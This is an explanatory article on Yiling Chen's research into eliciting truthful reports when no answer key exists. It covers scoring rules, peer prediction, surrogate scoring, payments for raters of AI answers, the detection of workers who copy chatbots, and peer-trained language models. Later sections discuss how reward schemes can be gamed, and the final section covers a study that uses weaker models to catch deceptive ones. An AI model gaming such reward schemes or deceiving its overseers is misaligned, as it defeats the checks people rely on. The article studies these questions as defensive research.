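# Yiling Chen's work on information elicitation and truthful reports from AI systems

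## How can honesty be rewarded when no one can check the answer?

Information elicitation is a field between economics and computer science that studies how to get people or machines to report what they know. The classic case is weather forecasting, where a forecaster states a probability of rain and anyone can later compare it with what happened. Many reports can't be checked this way. Nobody has an answer key for the quality of a restaurant, and on a website where volunteers classify galaxies, having experts check every answer would cost too much. Eliciting reports when the correct answer, or ground truth, is unavailable is called information elicitation without verification. People face the same difficulty when they grade an AI system that knows more than they do, and researchers have begun to try the field's methods on language models.

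An honest report states what the reporter believes, so it is accurate only if that belief is true. Payments mainly affect honesty, because reporters control what they say but not whether they are right. Payments can improve accuracy only by motivating reporters to put more effort into finding the answer.

Yiling Chen is one of the computer scientists who gave this problem its present form. She is Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard (Harvard SEAS, *Yiling Chen*). She trained first in economics, took a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University and, according to a University of Washington speaker biography, spent about two years at Yahoo! Research before Harvard. Her early work was on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so that the price serves as a forecast. These markets can settle their contracts only once it is known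 whether the event happened. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) surveyed both these markets and systems that score people against their peers. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) gave the first general definition of the problem for answers that can't be verified. A short Harvard University profile, *Yiling Chen*, describes an emphasis on the "robustness and integrity of AI systems" when people behave strategically. She appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, so her views on AI have to come from her papers.

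### When the outcome comes in

The unverifiable case borrows its main tool from the verifiable one. A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast, due once the outcome is known, that is highest in expectation only if the forecaster reports their true belief. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, write R(p, o) for the score of forecast p when outcome o occurs. The rule R is strictly proper if, for every belief p and every other forecast p′,

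E_p[R(p, o)] > E_p[R(p′, o)],

where E_p is the average the forecaster expects, given belief p.

Glenn Brier proposed the oldest such rule in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score charges a penalty of (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to pay

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

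The forecaster's report does not affect the term q(1 − q), and the term (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. This result depends on the squaring. If the forecaster instead earned r dollars when it rained and 1 − r dollars when it stayed dry, anyone who thought rain more likely than not would expect to earn more by reporting a higher r, and would do best to report a 100% chance.

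The leftover term is also useful because it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so a forecaster who gathers better evidence can expect a smaller penalty. A forecaster with a confident but mistaken belief will still report it honestly and lose money once the weather is known.

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Frongillo and Waggoner point out in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that scoring rules are, with the sign reversed, the loss functions that engineers minimise when they train machine-learning models.

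### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a school pays readers to sort essays into good and bad but has no answer key to check their reports against. Eighty percent of the essays are good, and each reader's impression is right 75% of the time. Given an essay's true quality, the readers' errors are independent of one another, an assumption called conditional independence. The obvious scheme is to pay two readers of the same essay a dollar each when their reports match.

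A reader can get a bad impression by reading a bad essay correctly (0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15) or by misreading a good one (0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20), so 35% of all impressions are bad. Two readers both get a bad impression of the same essay with probability 0.20 × 0.75² + 0.80 × 0.25² = 0.1625. When a reader has a bad impression, the chance that her peer shares it is therefore 0.1625 / 0.35, or about 0.46. If the peer is honest, saying "bad" earns her 46 cents on average and saying "good" earns her 54. So she says "good", and the school doesn't get the information it was paying for.

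The school can fix this by paying only for agreement above the base rate. It pays a dollar for a match and, whether or not the answers match, subtracts the overall frequency of the answer the reader gave. A reader with a bad impression now expects to earn 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 by saying "bad" and 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11 by saying "good". A reader with a good impression expects her peer to share it with probability 0.71, so she gains 0.06 by saying "good" and loses 0.06 by saying "bad". Honest answers earn more in both cases because a reader's impression makes her peer more likely than usual to share it, even if that probability stays below one half, as it does for a bad impression.

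In this example, an honest reader reports their impression of the essay. A reader with a bad impression who accounts for the base rate would still think the essay has a 57% chance of being good. Even so, the school wants the raw impression, because it can learn more from several impressions than from several verdicts that all rely on the same base rate.

### What agreement does draw out

Many systems successfully reward people just for agreeing. In the ESP Game, two players see the same picture, each types words that describe it, and both score when a word matches. The game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. To explain this success, Waggoner and Chen defined output agreement as any scheme that rewards two people more the closer their answers are. They proved that for any question with a single right response to each state of belief, some scheme of this type has a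 strict equilibrium in which both people answer according to their common knowledge. Common knowledge is what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. "Dog" is common knowledge between two strangers looking at a photograph of a dog, but the breed may not be, in which case a player who recognises it has no reason to type it.

Their central example shows how private knowledge gets lost. The right answer is "circle" in state X (40% probability) and "triangle" in states Y (35%) and Z (25%). Ann can tell only whether the state is X, and Ben can tell only whether it is Z. Each earns a dollar if their answers match.

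- Ben, if honest, says "circle" whenever the state is X or Y, since X is then the likelier at 53%.
- Ann, when she knows the state is Y or Z, is certain that the answer is "triangle". But she puts 58% on Y, where Ben would say "circle", so she says "circle" too.
- Ben now expects "circle" from Ann in every state and says it himself, even in Z.

In state Z, both players know for certain that the answer is "triangle", yet they say "circle". Even their common knowledge favors "triangle", with a probability of 60%. Waggoner and Chen do not claim that real players reason through these steps, and they proved that the drift ends at the common-knowledge answer when the question asks for an average, such as the average number of cells in a microscope image. No output agreement scheme can guarantee this result for questions about the most likely value or the median. Output agreement therefore suits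 questions that everyone in the group can answer, but it gives someone who knows more than the others no reason to report that extra knowledge.

### Finding the base rate

To correct for the base rate, the school needs a number that it can't get from a single pair of answers. The two best-known methods get this number from different sources.

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser assume that the operator already knows the probabilities that raters have in mind. They were concerned with online reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be happy, so a reward for agreement would discourage her from reporting the problem. In their method, the original form of peer prediction, the rater reports only her impression. The operator calculates what someone with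 that impression should expect a peer to report, then uses a strictly proper scoring rule to score this forecast against the peer's actual answer, called the reference report. Their numerical example uses the same probabilities as the essays. Under the logarithmic score, a rater with a bad impression expects −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she lies. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, since no one gains by lying as long as the others are honest. The operator can multiply all payments by a constant to cover the effort of forming an opinion, and add another constant so that nobody ends up paying to take part. But the method needs the raters' exact probabilities. Waggoner and Chen object that two diners who both give a restaurant four stars may expect quite different ratings from other people, if one of them is picky or particularly fond of the cuisine.

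Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person to give an answer and predict how everyone else will answer, so the operator needs no prior knowledge of the probabilities. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In the essay example, a reader with a bad impression expects 46% of readers to say "bad", but she expects the group's predictions to average only about 37%, because readers with good impressions will guess lower. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted, even though she thinks it is the minority view. The method requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and whose impressions are conditionally independent. The operator learns how impressions are distributed, which may be all an opinion survey needs, but not how those impressions relate to the facts.

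### When everyone gives the same answer

A truthful equilibrium is seldom the only one. If every reader calls every essay "good", no single reader gains by answering differently, and the school learns nothing. This equilibrium is uninformative because everyone gives the same answer whatever they know. Waggoner and Chen proved that almost every method in the field has one. They considered a simpler game in which the participants know nothing and just pick answers and collect payments. Any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the real one, because when peers ignore what they know, no one else has a reason to use what they know. John Nash proved in 1951 that a game with finitely many moves always has an equilibrium, so any method with a finite list of permitted answers has an uninformative one.

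One modest, practical remedy is to pair players at random, as the ESP Game does, so that the picture is the only thing they can coordinate on. An operator can also check a small share of the answers, or place a trusted participant in, say, one game in a thousand.

A stronger remedy is to have each person answer many similar questions. Frongillo and Waggoner trace this approach to a 2013 paper by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh. When readers grade many essays, the school can estimate the base rate from the reports themselves, by counting how often two readers match on the same essay and subtracting how often their reports match across different essays. Readers who always say "good" match every time on both counts and earn nothing. The essay example gives these average payments per report:

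| Payment | All readers honest | All readers say "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Original peer prediction, logarithmic score | −0.63 | −0.34 |
| Agreement on the same essay minus agreement across essays | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Under both plain agreement and the original peer prediction method, readers earn more by ignoring the essays than by reporting honestly. With many tasks, honest reporting earns them more, although ignoring the essays is still an equilibrium.

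Even with this correction, readers who all swap the words "good" and "bad" earn the same 0.08 as honest ones. Worse, if half the essays are long and every reader calls only the long ones good, they always match on the same essay and match half the time across essays, so they earn 0.50 without reading any of them. The subtraction also assumes that all the essays share one base rate and one pattern of errors. Later work has strengthened the guarantees. Frongillo and Waggoner credit Yuqing Kong with a method that achieves the strongest possible notion of truthfulness from a fixed number of questions. They also list Chen's surrogate scoring rules, which in some settings use peers' reports to reproduce the incentives of a proper scoring rule.

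### What no payment can do

All these methods make assumptions, either about what the operator knows or about how the participants' knowledge is related. Waggoner and Chen proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. If payments depend only on the reports, and the operator does not adjust them to the participants' information, no method makes honesty strictly better than lying in every situation. A flat fee does not meet this standard because it pays the same for honesty and for every lie. Their proof considers an expert among people who know nothing relevant. Her peers' answers are the same whatever she has seen, so a report that pays best after one observation pays best after all of them.

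Zhang and Chen asked how much an operator could achieve with full knowledge of the probabilities. They showed that when two conditions hold, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest and every dishonest answer pays less. The first is that the question is "signal specific", meaning that no response counts as honest for two different private observations. (Asking people to report what they observed meets this condition.) The second is that stochastic relevance fails, meaning that at least one person could make two different observations and still have the same expectations about what the others, taken together, observed.

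Suppose one reader can spot plagiarism, the others cannot, and plagiarised essays give them the same mix of impressions as original ones. She expects the same reports from her peers whether or not she finds plagiarism, so any given answer has the same expected payment in both cases. She can therefore swap her two answers without lowering her expected payment. Knowing all the probabilities does not help the school, because it can only compare her answer with reports that are unrelated to what she found.

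Zhang and Chen showed that, when people are asked what they observed, honesty can be made a strict equilibrium exactly when stochastic relevance holds. Their method generalises the original peer prediction method and scores each report as a forecast of everyone else's, but the operator must know the probabilities. They also designed a version for groups of three or more that doesn't require this knowledge. Each person reports an observation, then sees one other person's report and predicts what the rest observed. A participant's pay depends on her own prediction and on the prediction of whoever saw her report, so she loses money by misleading that person. This version needs a slightly stronger condition, which is that her observation must still improve the forecast of someone who already has an observation of their own.

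Zhang and Chen consider stochastic relevance a weak requirement that most real situations probably meet. That is plausible, but the theorem guarantees only that there is some penalty for lying, and it may be tiny. In the essay example, the penalty for a false "good" is about 0.06 under the logarithmic score. As an expert's knowledge becomes less related to anything her peers can see, the penalty falls towards zero, and the operator has to multiply the payments by a larger and larger factor to keep the same incentive.

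## How can a person's report be scored without the right answer?

Peer prediction usually scores a report by its relation to other people's reports, so a high score is weak evidence that the report was accurate. This is a problem for organisers who need to know who is accurate. Suppose a research funder asks several hundred people how likely each of a few hundred published studies is to replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would give the same result. Most of those repeats will never happen, so the funder can't use an ordinary scoring rule. For cases like this, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring each forecast against a noisy stand-in for the ground truth and correcting for the stand-in's error rates. On average, a forecaster earns what a strictly proper scoring rule would have paid if the funder had known the ground truth.

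### Scoring against a noisy stand-in

Suppose first that the funder has a rough yes-or-no indicator for each study and knows its error rates. If a study would replicate, the indicator is wrongly "no" with probability e₊ = 0.2. If it would not, the indicator is wrongly "yes" with probability e₋ = 0.3. Applying the Brier score directly to this indicator would reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Someone who gives a study an 80% chance of replicating expects the indicator to be "yes" 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), so she would get her best expected score by forecasting 70%.

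Write S(q, 1) for the score that a forecast q should earn if the study would replicate, and S(q, 0) for the score it should earn if not. The surrogate scoring rule R pays

R(q, yes) = [(1 − e₋) S(q, 1) − e₊ S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

R(q, no) = [(1 − e₊) S(q, 0) − e₋ S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

Any strictly proper scoring rule can serve as S. Take the Brier score, turned into a reward by subtracting the penalty from 1. A forecast of 0.8 should then earn 0.96 if the study would replicate and 0.36 if not. The formulas pay

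R(0.8, yes) = (0.7 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.36) / 0.5 = 1.2

R(0.8, no) = (0.8 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 0.96) / 0.5 = 0.

Neither payment is a real Brier score, but the average payment equals the Brier score the forecast would earn if the true outcome were known. When the study would replicate, the indicator is "yes" 80% of the time, so the forecast earns 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 on average. When it would not, the indicator is "yes" 30% of the time, so the forecast earns 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 on average. This holds for every forecast, so the forecaster does best by reporting her true belief, just as she would under the Brier score itself.

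The correction makes payments more variable. A forecaster with an 80% belief expects a payment of 0.84 under either rule, but its standard deviation is 0.24 with the ground truth and 0.55 with the indicator. The variation grows as the sum of the indicator's two error rates approaches 1, because the formulas divide by 1 minus that sum. If the sum is exactly 1, the indicator is equally likely to be "yes" whether or not the study would replicate, so no correction can recover any information from it. The formulas come from machine learning, where Natarajan and colleagues had used them to train classifiers on mislabelled examples.

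### Estimating the error rates

In practice the funder has only the forecasts. To score one forecaster, it picks one of her peers at random for each study. It then flips a weighted coin to turn that peer's forecast into a "yes" or "no", so a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" 70% of the time. The result is the reference report. Its error rates reflect both the peers' mistakes and the randomness of the coin flip.

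The funder now has three unknowns: the two error rates and the share p of studies that would replicate. It can solve for them by counting, across many studies, how often one peer's answer is "yes", how often two peers' answers both are, and how often three peers' answers all are. If the peers' errors are independent given the truth, these frequencies satisfy

p(1 − e₊) + (1 − p)e₋ = 0.60

p(1 − e₊)² + (1 − p)e₋² = 0.42

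p(1 − e₊)³ + (1 − p)e₋³ = 0.318,

where the numbers on the right are what the funder might observe. If peers' answers had nothing to do with the studies, two of them would both be "yes" 0.60² = 36% of the time, so the extra 6 points reflect what the peers know. Let h be the rate of "yes" for studies that would replicate and l the rate for those that would not. The equations give

h + l = (0.318 − 0.60 × 0.42) / (0.42 − 0.60²) = 1.1

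h × l = (0.60 × 0.318 − 0.42²) / (0.42 − 0.60²) = 0.24.

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.8 and 0.3. Taking h as the larger recovers the error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and the first equation gives p = 0.6.

### The mirrored world

The algebra shows that the reference report is "yes" 80% of the time for one kind of study and 30% of the time for the other, but not which rate belongs to the studies that replicate. The same frequencies of 0.60, 0.42 and 0.318 would arise in a mirrored world where only 40% of studies replicate and everyone flips their answers, making the error rates 0.7 and 0.8. Matching four or more peers doesn't help, because Liu and colleagues proved that the first three frequencies determine all the later ones.

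The funder therefore has to know whether more or fewer than half of the studies would replicate, though not how many. If the funder gets this wrong, the payments reward the opposite of the truth. A forecast of 0.8 then averages 0.36 on studies that would replicate and 0.96 on studies that would not, so people do best by inverting their beliefs. If exactly half would replicate, there is no majority to know, and the method can't be used to distinguish the two worlds.

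When the funder does know which outcome is more common, the method can cope with peers who lie. Suppose one forecaster is honest and all of her peers invert their forecasts. The funder then estimates e₊ = 0.8 and e₋ = 0.7, so a forecast of 0.8 earns nothing when the reference report is "yes" and 1.2 when it is "no". The honest forecaster still averages 0.96 if the true outcome is "yes" and 0.36 if it is "no".

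### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues call this property dominant uniform strategy truthfulness. As long as each person applies a single strategy to all their tasks, honest reporting gives the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. Honesty is strictly best whenever the peers' average forecast carries some information about the truth. If all the peers forecast 90% for every study, the error rates sum to 1 and the method pays nothing, so nobody profits from an uninformative equilibrium.

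The guarantee depends on several conditions besides knowing the commoner outcome:

- The tasks must be alike before anyone looks at them, as studies from one journal in one year might be, and each person must be equally skilled at all of them.
- Conditional independence must hold.
- Each person must use the same strategy throughout. Someone who always shades forecasts towards 50% meets this condition, but someone who is honest about psychology and guesses about economics does not.
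- Every task needs at least three reports.

Conditional independence is the hardest of these to ensure, because a shared mistake counts as evidence that the peers are right. Liu and colleagues note that several rival methods work with more complicated links between people's answers and need only one peer per task. The method doesn't require an objective answer. It would work for grading essays if an essay's underlying quality were the only reason readers' opinions agreed.

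With limited data the estimates are only approximate, and a denominator near zero could produce an enormous payment. The operator can avoid this by paying nothing when the denominator is below a small threshold. If people report in whole percentages, honesty remains the best strategy given enough tasks and people. Questions with more than two outcomes are harder. With three outcomes there are eight unknowns and six mirrored solutions, so the operator must know how the outcomes rank from most to least common.

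### A test on 14 sets of forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on existing forecasts for yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. Four datasets came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and three from a similar contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven came from MIT, where students and lab colleagues answered questions about state capitals, art prices and trivia. For each forecaster, the researchers calculated a surrogate score from the forecasts alone and compared it with the true score.

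They did this for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a score for how well a forecaster ranks questions from least to most likely. The regression lines had slopes of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.84, whereas surrogate scores that matched the true ones would have given a slope of 1. Scores in this test measured error, so the surrogate scores, which were about 20% too low, made forecasters look more accurate than they were, as one would expect if they tended to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores by a constant such as 1.25, which would leave the incentives unchanged.

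The surrogate scores were better at ranking forecasters than at estimating each one's true score. Their correlation with the true scores exceeded 0.8 under all three scoring rules on nine of the 14 datasets, more than for any of the four rival methods. Identifying the best forecasters was harder. Of the top tenth by surrogate Brier score, 40% were in the true top tenth. That was better than the rival methods and the 10% expected by chance, but a contest that awarded prizes this way would still give most of them to people outside the true top tenth.

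Most of these datasets were also favorable test cases. They averaged between 18 and about 1,300 forecasts per question, and in the seven tournament datasets the majority was right on at least 86% of questions. When the researchers cut the data to four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell. The surrogate scores still had a correlation above 0.5 on more datasets than the rival methods did. But a simpler method, which scores each forecast against an adjusted average of all the forecasts, exceeded 0.8 more often under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

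No forecaster in these datasets was rewarded using surrogate scores. The test therefore measures how well the method estimates accuracy from existing forecasts, and gives no evidence on whether paying people by surrogate score would make them honest.

### Paying raters who compare AI answers

Many AI developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. These judgments usually have no answer key. They are also linked, because if answer A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is probably better than C. This breaks the assumption of independent tasks behind surrogate scoring rules and similar methods.

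In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) based a payment on this link. Suppose a rater says that A is better than B. The operator picks a third answer, C, and looks up how a second rater compared it with B and how a third compared it with A. The first rater earns 2 if the other two reports put C below A and above B, loses 2 if they put C above A and below B, and gets nothing if they put C above both or below both.

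The payment works because a rater who prefers A to B has reason to think that A is good and B is bad, so C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. If every order of the three answers is equally likely and each rater judges any pair correctly 80% of the time, an honest rater expects to gain 0.24, and one who reports the opposite expects to lose 0.24. If the other raters answer without looking, her expected payment is zero whatever she reports. Honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except the one in which all the raters flip their answers. That one pays the same because the method uses no outside knowledge to tell flipped answers from honest ones.

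Chen and colleagues tested the payment on an existing survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women of similar age and background who had taken more than five minutes over the task, so that tastes would be fairly uniform. Over 75% of them would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones. A second test used the music site Last.fm, with a bonus for matching a friend and a penalty for matching a stranger. When the question was whether users listened to Lady Gaga, 76% would have received a positive payment. The average payment was 0.37, compared with close to zero for random answers.

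In both tests, raters would have earned more for their real opinions than for random guesses. The researchers did not pay anyone, so the tests can't show how raters would respond to money. The theory also assumes that raters are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues think this is reasonable for judging the quality of language-model answers but not for polarised subjects such as politics, where a rater whose pay depends on people with opposite tastes may do better by lying.

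If each rater ranks several answers, an even simpler payment may be enough. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay a rater for each pair of answers that she and a peer put in the same order. Plain agreement works better here than for essay grades because, if the answers look alike in advance, neither order is the more popular choice. Under standard models of noisy ranking, her peer is then always more likely to agree with her view of a pair than to disagree. Ranking honestly also gives her the best chance of reaching any given score, which matters to a worker who needs a minimum score to be rehired and doesn't care about the average.

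Raters could still agree in advance on a fixed ranking, such as the order in which the answers appear. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater. The only other strategy that then scores as well as honesty is completely reversing every ranking.

### Raters who copy a language model

Shuffling can't stop raters from pasting the task into the same chatbot. Their answers would then agree closely without any human judgment, and most peer prediction methods would reward them for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), including Yang Liu, first author on *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, tried to detect this in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They cite an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to cheat on a summarising task.

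In their method, the requester has a language model label the questions and groups them by label. Within each group, the requester scores workers by how often they agree on the same question minus how often their answers agree across different questions. Workers who copy the model give nearly the same answer to every question in a group, so they agree about as often across questions as on the same one and score close to zero. Workers who use their own judgment still agree on particular questions in ways that the model's label doesn't predict.

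The researchers took real human labels and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied a language model, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by the chance that a real worker outscores a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On 10,461 comparisons of language-model answers, with cheaters who copied GPT-4, the new method reached 0.85 and the four older ones between 0.65 and 0.70. On social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, it reached 0.85 to 0.94, but the best older method was only 0.01 or 0.02 behind. The new method was therefore clearly better only on preference data, the kind that developers use to train models.

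Zhang and colleagues also found that the method depends on which model the requester uses. If the cheaters use a different one, their answers often stay correlated in ways that the requester's labels don't account for. The requester can partly fix this by running several candidate models and taking each worker's lowest score. The method is meant to catch lazy cheating and offers little protection against someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer. It also treats human judgment as the standard, so it could reward the wrong agreement if models became much better than people at the task. The test used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, all far weaker than those of late 2026. Cheaters who copy a stronger model may be harder to tell apart from careful workers.

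### Checking a single source

All these methods need several people to answer the same or related questions. A hospital that reports diagnoses to an insurer has no such peers. In *Data Reliability Scoring*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead use other observations, such as cheap blood tests, that depend on the true diagnoses in an unknown way.

Their Gram determinant score measures how much the distribution of observations differs between reported values. Suppose half the patients are ill, and a blood test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Of all patients, 40% are ill with a positive test, 10% are ill with a negative test, 15% are healthy with a positive test, and 35% are healthy with a negative test. If the hospital correctly reports who is ill, these percentages can be drawn as two arrows, (0.40, 0.10) and (0.15, 0.35), and the parallelogram they span has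 an area of 0.125. If the hospital misreports a fifth of each group, the arrows move closer together and the area falls to 0.075. If it reports at random, the arrows lie on the same line and the area is zero.

In this example, misreporting shrinks the area by 40%. A better or worse blood test would change the areas with and without misreporting in the same proportion, so the insurer can rank hospital datasets without knowing how accurate the test is, as long as the datasets describe the same patients. Chen and colleagues proved that this is the only score, apart from rescaled versions of it, that gives the same ranking whatever the side observation. The score can't detect when every "ill" and "healthy" has been swapped, because the swap leaves the area unchanged.

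## Do language models answer better when scored against one another?

The guarantees described so far assume reporters who understand the payment rule, work out what their peers will do and choose the best reply. A language model is instead trained by repeatedly sampling its answers and making the better-rewarded ones slightly more likely. A truthful equilibrium is therefore of little use if training never reaches it.

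### From rational reporters to learners

Chen and two of her co-authors on *Carrot and Stick* studied this problem in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022), before anyone had tried peer prediction as a training signal for language models. They consider two reporters, Alice and Bob, who answer an endless series of yes-or-no tasks. Each earns a dollar for matching the other's current answer and loses a dollar for matching the other's previous one, so the payment subtracts agreement across tasks, as in the essay example. On each task, each reporter chooses among four strategies: report honestly, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no".

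A common standard for learning rules is "no regret", which means that in the long run the learner earns on average at least as much as the best single strategy would have. Feng and colleagues proved that this standard doesn't guarantee truthful reports. If Bob always says "yes", all four of Alice's strategies earn her nothing, so she can also say "yes" forever without regret.

They then studied rules that choose a strategy based only on how much each strategy would have earned so far. These rules treat equal totals equally, never favor a lower total over a higher one, and almost always pick the leader once it is far enough ahead. Fixed-parameter versions of two standard algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, are examples. Giving the same answer every time can't become the dominant strategy, because its total never exceeds a dollar. Either honesty or its opposite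 is always at least tied for the lead, so the learners keep trying it. Once both learners have built up a large total for honesty, each one's honest reports raise what the other earns by being honest, and the lead keeps growing. The pair ends up either always reporting honestly or always reporting the opposite, and the definition of "truthful convergence" covers both.

The 2022 theorem applied to every rule in the family. In November 2026, after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the convergence claim, Feng and colleagues added the condition that the chance of choosing anything but the leading strategy must shrink fast enough as its lead grows. Without this condition, the probability of choosing the winning strategy still approaches 1, but the learners may keep occasionally choosing others. Feng and colleagues also concede in the revision that the original simulations violated one of the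 theorem's assumptions, so they can't confirm the theorem.

That assumption is demanding because each kind of match must be more likely than each kind of mismatch. The essay example doesn't meet it. Two readers both get a bad impression 16% of the time, but 19% of the time the first gets a bad impression and the second a good one. A language model also has far more than four strategies. The theorem shows that learners can become honest without reasoning their way to it, but it doesn't cover how developers train language models.

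### Three models that learn from each other's answers

Chen's own experiment with language models came four years later. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models together without an answer key: Gemma-2-2B from Google, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta and Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba. The procedure makes five passes through a set of questions, and shuffles the order of the models before each pass. For each question it works as follows:

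1. The first model answers. The second answers after seeing the first answer, and the third after seeing both. The third answer becomes the reference report.
2. For each of the two earlier answers, the procedure calculates the pointwise mutual information between that answer and the reference, which is how much seeing the one raises or lowers the log-probability of the other:

   r = log p(reference | question, own answer) − log p(reference | question).

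Both probabilities come from the model that wrote the earlier answer. The score r becomes a weight, α = 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)), which falls from 1 towards 0 as r rises. Each of the first two models trains on its own answer, with the size of the update multiplied by α. The last model trains at full weight on the reference, which is its own answer.

The researchers tested the models on SimulEq (simultaneous equations), MATH-500-Numeric (harder problems with whole-number answers) and MultiArith (arithmetic word problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models. The two comparison methods, which appear in the paper's appendix, train a model on its own answers or on answers that agree with a majority vote.

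| Benchmark | Before training | Own answers | Majority answers | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500-Numeric | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| MultiArith | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The average gains were 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points. Gains varied widely between models. On MultiArith, Llama gained 7.7 points and Gemma 0.9. Larger models, with three to eight billion parameters, also improved.

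The paper's main text uses different baselines, in which each model was trained separately on 500 problems with known answers from another dataset. This training brought small or inconsistent gains. But the comparison favors the new method, which trained the models on the test questions, though without their answers. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to new questions, and Feng and colleagues list this as future work. They also point out that the best single model after training beats a majority vote of the three original models, but Qwen already beat that vote on all three benchmarks before any training.

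The researchers also measured the generator-verifier gap. One model, the generator, writes several answers to a question, and another, the verifier, picks the one it gives the highest probability. The gap is how much more often the picked answer is correct than a single answer from the generator. The sum of each generator's largest gap fell by 40% on SimulEq, 27% on MATH-500-Numeric and 26% on MultiArith. The researchers conclude that the generators had learned some of the judgment of the strongest verifiers. But the gap also shrinks whenever single answers improve more than picked ones, whatever the cause, so this is weak evidence for how the method works.

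### What the weighting does

The loss function trains each of the first two models on the answer it has just written, so every update makes that answer more likely, and the weight determines only by how much. This conflicts with Feng and colleagues' explanation of the gains, which is that a model whose answer fits poorly with the reference receives a larger update that pushes it towards the group's answer.

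Suppose a model gets an equation wrong and the reference is right. If the wrong answer lowers the log-probability of the reference by 6, its weight is 0.88. A correct answer that raised the log-probability by 6 would have a weight of 0.12. The method therefore reinforces the wrong answer about seven times as strongly as it would the right one, whereas an ordinary peer prediction reward would favor the right answer.

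The gains must then come from something else in the procedure. A likely source is that models read each other's work before answering. The last model sees two earlier attempts and trains at full weight on its own answer, and shuffling gives different models this position. A model may be learning to produce on its own the better answers it gives with help. The low weights could also help by keeping models from training too much on questions where they already agree. The appendix baselines can't separate these explanations because their models don't answer in turn. Separating them would take a run in which models answer in turn but every update has the same weight, and the paper doesn't include one.

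The paper's theory doesn't answer the question either. Its equations assume that a model improves whenever the group's combined signal is better than the model itself, which is what needs explaining. Taken literally, they also predict that every model eventually reaches a perfect score, but the measured gains levelled off within a few passes.

The experiment measured accuracy, not honesty, since it did not compare a model's answers with its beliefs. A model that solves more equations may have become better at algebra or at using what it already knew.

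### Catching a liar with a weaker model

A team at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI tested deception directly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, also use pointwise mutual information, but they reward high scores and have a separate model do the calculation. The source is the model whose answer earns the score. The target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert, which may be much weaker than either, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

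log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where both probabilities are the expert's. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. All the models take turns as source and target, and each one's score adds up its results over every target and expert. A logarithmic score keeps the expert's own predictions honest.

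The researchers first show the expert three earlier questions with answers from both models, as examples of how the two models' answers tend to relate. They then measure the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact words on a new question. These answers typically run to several hundred words, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

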